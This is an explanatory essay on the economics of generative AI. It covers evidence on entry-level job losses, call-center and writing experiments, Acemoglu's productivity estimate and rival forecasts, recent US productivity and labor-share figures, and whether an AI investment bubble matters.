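Employment data can show whether jobs are disappearing where AI is already useful, though they can't settle what machines will do in 2047. The best-known evidence that jobs are disappearing comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with high and low exposure to AI.

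Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, a figure revised to 16 percent that November. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The three economists compared workers within the same companies, so one company's bad year can't explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and the number of jobs changed far more than pay did.

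AI probably isn't the whole explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The result holds when technology companies are excluded, but the decline began soon after ChatGPT came out, when few employers had reorganized work around it.

The main evidence on the other side is a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no detectable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week, and few employers would dismiss anyone over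 a saving that small.

These two studies conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly measured the pay and hours of people who already had jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found losses among people just starting out. If an accounting firm keeps its accountants but stops recruiting graduates, the accountants' pay and hours may not change. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, when most people were still using AI as a chatbot.

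The American economy shows no sign of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in March 2026, slightly lower than in March 2020, and hourly earnings were stable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But a national average can hide a loss of entry-level jobs. If, hypothetically, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent decline in their employment would remove about a quarter of 1 percent of all jobs, and some of those people would find other work.

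In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. The computer scientist Cal Newport notes in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that other AI executives have since retreated from their predictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and Amodei now speaks of AI replacing large parts of jobs rather than whole ones. Amodei's current view is closer to what Acemoglu and Autor have held all along, but if AI takes over most of a job's tasks, employers may still need fewer people to do it.

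### What agents change

The low estimates of 2024 were about AI that answered questions or recognized images. In January 2025, Coy reported that Google was putting much of its effort into agents, which James Manyika, a senior vice president there, described as working *for* people. Agents can now operate other software, search a company's files, write a program, run it and correct the errors. They often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

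This affects both numbers in Acemoglu's multiplication. AI can do more tasks, such as the paralegal's court filings and scheduling. More of those tasks are also worth automating, because an agent that completes a long piece of work saves more wages than a chatbot that helps with one step. Employers still have to connect agents to their own systems, check the results and take responsibility for mistakes. But these costs can fall as agents become more reliable, so today's costs are a weak basis for a ten-year forecast.

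Agents are most capable at programming, so it should provide the earliest test. The Philadelphia Inquirer described demand for software engineers as booming in May 2026, even though Anthropic's coding agent was "a marvel." A month later, the introduction to *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (2026), a Times conversation with Acemoglu and Mollick, said that programmers "look like an endangered species" to new graduates. Both descriptions could be accurate, since in the ADP data, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while older developers did much better.

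So far, the most capable AI agents haven't eliminated software engineering, the occupation they are best at. One likely reason is that companies order more software when it gets cheaper, and each project still needs an engineer to decide what to build and check that it works. If agents become able to do the checking too, companies could order far more software without hiring more engineers.

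## How much AI raises output, and who gains

If companies can order more software without hiring more engineers, the country produces more, but the engineers don't necessarily earn more. In 2023 economists were mostly excited about the extra output, because two early experiments had found large gains.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Starting in late 2020, their employer gave some of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's language models. It suggested replies that only the agents could see and that they were free to ignore.

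Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 14 percent gain in 2023, before revising the paper. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30 percent. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their answers fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

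The company couldn't give everyone the assistant at once because only two people taught the three-hour introductory class and the budget limited the number of licenses. Agents on the same team therefore started at different times. In October 2020 about 5 percent of a typical team had access, and by January about 70 percent did.

This staggered start let the three economists separate the effect of the assistant from differences between agents. Those who eventually received it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, while those who never did resolved 1.7. With the assistant, the first group resolved 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would credit the software with a gain of 47 percent, much of which came from other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared changes over time. Suppose one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.4 issues an hour after getting the assistant, while a colleague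 still waiting for it goes from 2.0 to 2.1 over the same months. The assistant then gets credit for the difference of 0.3, or 15 percent. (The two agents are invented.)

The likely explanation is that the assistant spread the best agents' habits. Its developers had labeled the top performers' conversations and trained the model to favor replies like theirs. Good agents ask more questions before deciding what is wrong. After the assistant arrived, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. When the software went down, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it. This would also explain why the best agents gained little, since the suggestions were based on their own work.

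In the second experiment, two MIT doctoral students, Noy and Zhang, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Average time fell 40 percent, quality rose 18 percent, and the gap between workers again narrowed. Random assignment makes this a cleaner test than the call center study, but the tasks were short and ready-made, whereas in an office somebody also has to decide what needs writing. Noy told MIT News it was too early to say whether the effect on society would be good or bad.

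None of Coy's confirmed columns shows him discussing either experiment, not even the one from January 2025 that quotes Brynjolfsson at length.

### From one task to the whole economy

Michigan Public (2023) called the call-center results "potentially great news for the economy." But a large gain in one task can be a small gain for a country. Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of writing Noy and Zhang tested. Saving 40 percent of that time frees 1.6 hours, or 4 percent of the week. If one worker in four has such a job, the saving is 1 percent of all working hours, and it adds to national output only if people use the time to produce something else. Some of that work may also add nothing to the total, since two rival companies that both write better sales letters may just take customers from each other.

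Acemoglu did this calculation for the American economy in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He relied on a result called Hulten's theorem, by which the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. His calculation has four steps:

1. AI will profitably affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, an estimate that depends on the study of computer-vision costs.
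2. It will cut labor costs in those tasks by 27 percent, the average of the call center's 14 percent and the writing experiment's 40.
3. Labor makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent.

The estimate is a total for ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen warned readers not to mistake the figure, then 0.71 percent, for an annual one. He would have found an extra 0.71 percentage points every year plausible.

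Acemoglu thought even his estimate might be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A support agent either solves the customer's problem or doesn't, so a model can learn from thousands of successes. Many other tasks depend more on context and have no clear measure of success. In the first draft, allowing for these harder tasks lowered the estimate to less than 0.55 percent.

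### Why the forecasts are so far apart

In 2023 Goldman Sachs economists forecast that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years and raise global output by 7 percent, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) recount in *Rebalancing AI*. The US gain would compound to about 16 percent over the decade. Acemoglu (2024) replied that neither economic theory nor the data supported such forecasts.

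Part of the gap between Goldman's and Acemoglu's forecasts comes from what they measured. Goldman forecast labor productivity, which also rises when companies buy more equipment, while Acemoglu forecast total factor productivity, which excludes that effect. But they disagreed mainly about how much companies will use AI. Goldman's economists thought AI could affect two-thirds of American and European workers, according to The Jordan Times. Their 7 percent estimate also depended on "widespread" adoption, a condition quoted in The Economist's *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence*.

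The result of Acemoglu's formula is sensitive to both of his numbers. The first row below is his, and the others are invented.

| | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More tasks worth automating | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Larger savings per task | 4.6% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Both | 20% | 40% | 8% |

His estimate of the savings is based on tools that helped a person with a task. Agents that finish tasks alone could raise both numbers, so 0.66 percent now looks better as an estimate of what the chatbots of 2023 could do than as a forecast for 2034.

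The formula also leaves out some ways AI could raise output, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that these include the most important ones, above all faster research. Cheaper customer support raises output once, but faster research could raise it by more every year. If research improved enough to lift productivity growth from 1 percent a year to 2, output would be about 10 percent higher after a decade, and the gap would keep widening. In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) based much of their optimism on this possibility.

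Brynjolfsson also expects the gains to arrive late. He, Daniel Rock and the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Syverson explains it in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to reorganize the business around AI. Its measured output falls by about 10 percent, because statisticians count the reorganization as an expense, not as output. If the 100 employees later produce 15 percent more, measured productivity jumps, but some of the jump is a return on the uncounted work of reorganizing. Syverson and his coauthors found that with earlier technologies the period of undercounting could last well over a decade.

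This theory is hard to test because weak productivity figures are equally consistent with a delayed boom and no boom. To his credit, Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, his longtime coauthor Andrew McAfee quotes him as seeing the economy enter a "harvest phase" in the 2025 data.

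But Brynjolfsson could win the bet without being right about generative AI. Rock, who also expects him to win, told McAfee that any effect of AI in today's statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to have affected them.

### Who gets the gain in a call center

A tool that helps novices catch up with experts is good for equality within the job, but it doesn't guarantee higher wages or a higher labor share. Suppose a call center charges $10 for each issue it resolves, and an agent who resolves two an hour earns $10 an hour, or half the revenue. With the assistant, the agent resolves 2.3 issues an hour and brings in $23. If the wage stays at $10, the agent's share falls to about 43 percent.

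If the wage stays at $10, the agent's share falls to 43 percent and the owner keeps the gain. At $11 the agent earns more than before but still gets a smaller share, 48 percent. Only at $11.50 does the share return to half. Or the call center's clients may bargain the price down to about $8.70 an issue, so that they gain and neither the agent nor the owner does. (These figures are invented too.)

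How well agents fare depends largely on how hard they are to replace, and the assistant makes them easier to replace. An employer has less reason to pay extra for six months' experience if a newcomer can do equally well after two months with the assistant. So although the performance gap narrowed because novices got better, the pay gap could narrow because experienced agents earn less. This fits Autor's argument that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce.

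Performance bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay at the company. If managers raised bonus targets as average output rose, agents would have to resolve more issues to earn the same bonus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, so they couldn't tell whether this happened. They found that customers became politer and asked for a manager less often, and that fewer new agents quit. These changes benefit workers, but lower turnover also saves the employer money, because replacing an agent costs $10,000 to $20,000.

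The best agents gained little from the software, even though their conversations helped train it and it made their skill less rare. They followed its suggestions more over time, although this made their answers slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay such workers for the data they provide.

Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They say history contradicts this belief when machines mainly replace workers. The call-center study can't settle whether they are right. Because 89 percent of its agents worked abroad, even a generous raise for them would hardly affect America's labor share.

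### The national figures

American labor productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The higher figure of 3.6 percent in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is for a single quarter, converted to an annual rate, and quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend.

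Syverson estimates that productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted a decade, output per person would end up about 7 percent higher than at the 2010s rate. That would be a large gain, but growth would still be slower than in the boom of 1995 to 2004, when it was nearly 3 percent a year.

AI probably did not start the faster growth, which began months before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at a high rate as the pandemic eased. Growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2022, although many more people were using AI.

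Still, AI may be contributing to productivity growth now. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work but only 13 percent used it daily. If those daily users had all become 15 percent more productive, like the call-center agents, and other workers' productivity had stayed the same, national productivity would have risen by about 2 percent. That is roughly 0.65 points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release, nearly the whole speedup. The assumption is generous, since many daily users probably use AI for only part of their work, but the calculation shows that the effect could be more than negligible.

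Comparisons across industries are also inconclusive. Syverson finds that productivity growth picked up more in sectors that use more AI, but the relationship is so weak that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens the correlation because it improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is statistically risky.

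Baily and colleagues also call the effect on productivity uncertain. They are more hopeful about the future because generative AI is spreading, improving and leading to other inventions, as electricity and computers did, and because it may make research more efficient. These characteristics of AI support Brynjolfsson's view that the gains could last, but don't show how large they will be.

The figures on pay are more worrying. According to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), the labor share fell to 52.8 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947. It had been 53.7 percent a quarter earlier and 63.9 percent in early 2000.

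Generative AI can't have caused most of that decline, because much of it came before ChatGPT. In *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (2026), Nileena Sunil blames automation, globalization and weaker unions, much the same forces Coy and Autor discussed in January 2022. The recent drop is harder to explain. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. AI could be adding to profits by replacing workers, but also by bringing huge sales to chipmakers and other suppliers with relatively few employees, which would lower the labor share even if AI replaced nobody.

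### From call centers to the back office

National statistics don't separate AI's effects from everything else, so it helps to look again at customer support for software, where economists first measured a gain. Cheaper support doesn't cause people to have more software problems. If the number of problems stays the same, agents who work 15 percent faster need about 13 percent fewer hours. AI that answers customers directly reduces the work further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that companies might respond to the gains either by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace agents altogether.

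The same could happen beyond call centers. Many economists worry more about customer service representatives, bookkeepers and payroll clerks than about programmers, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Forget Coders. The Real AI Threat Is In the Back Office*. There are tens of millions of such jobs, and demand for payroll processing is unlikely to grow the way demand for software has.

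### Coy on the bubble

In *Who Cares If AI Is a Bubble?* (2025), written for The Free Press eight months after his Times newsletter ended, Coy argued that investors might lose a fortune on AI while the public benefited. More than 100 companies made cars a century ago, and most lost their investors' money, but a powerful industry emerged. The dot-com crash destroyed Pets.com and eToys, but Amazon and eBay survived.

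Coy quoted Robert Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. Atkinson said that society's return on a new technology is usually two or three times what investors earn, because much of the benefit goes to the people who use it.

Atkinson's ratio supports Coy if AI makes money, but it helps his case less if the bubble bursts, since doubling a loss only gives a bigger loss. If investors put in $100 and get back $60, other people have to gain more than $40 for the spending to have been worth it. They may well gain that much, but the ratio isn't evidence that they would.

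Baily and colleagues estimate that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips, the kind used for AI, fell by about 24 percent a year between 2007 and 2024. At that rate, the computing power bought at the peak of a boom would cost less than a third as much five years later. After a crash, the more lasting benefits would be better software and companies that had learned how to use it. Brynjolfsson's delayed boom also depends on these.

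Coy wrote that it won't matter to the general public which investors win, only how people use all the AI capacity. In January 2025 he had imagined the unemployed living on the charity of billionaires. By October he was quoting Atkinson, who called it "ridiculous" to think that a few "gazillionaires" would dominate AI. Atkinson may be right about consumers, who gain when competition lowers prices. But a call-center agent who loses a job recovers little of the lost pay through cheaper customer service.
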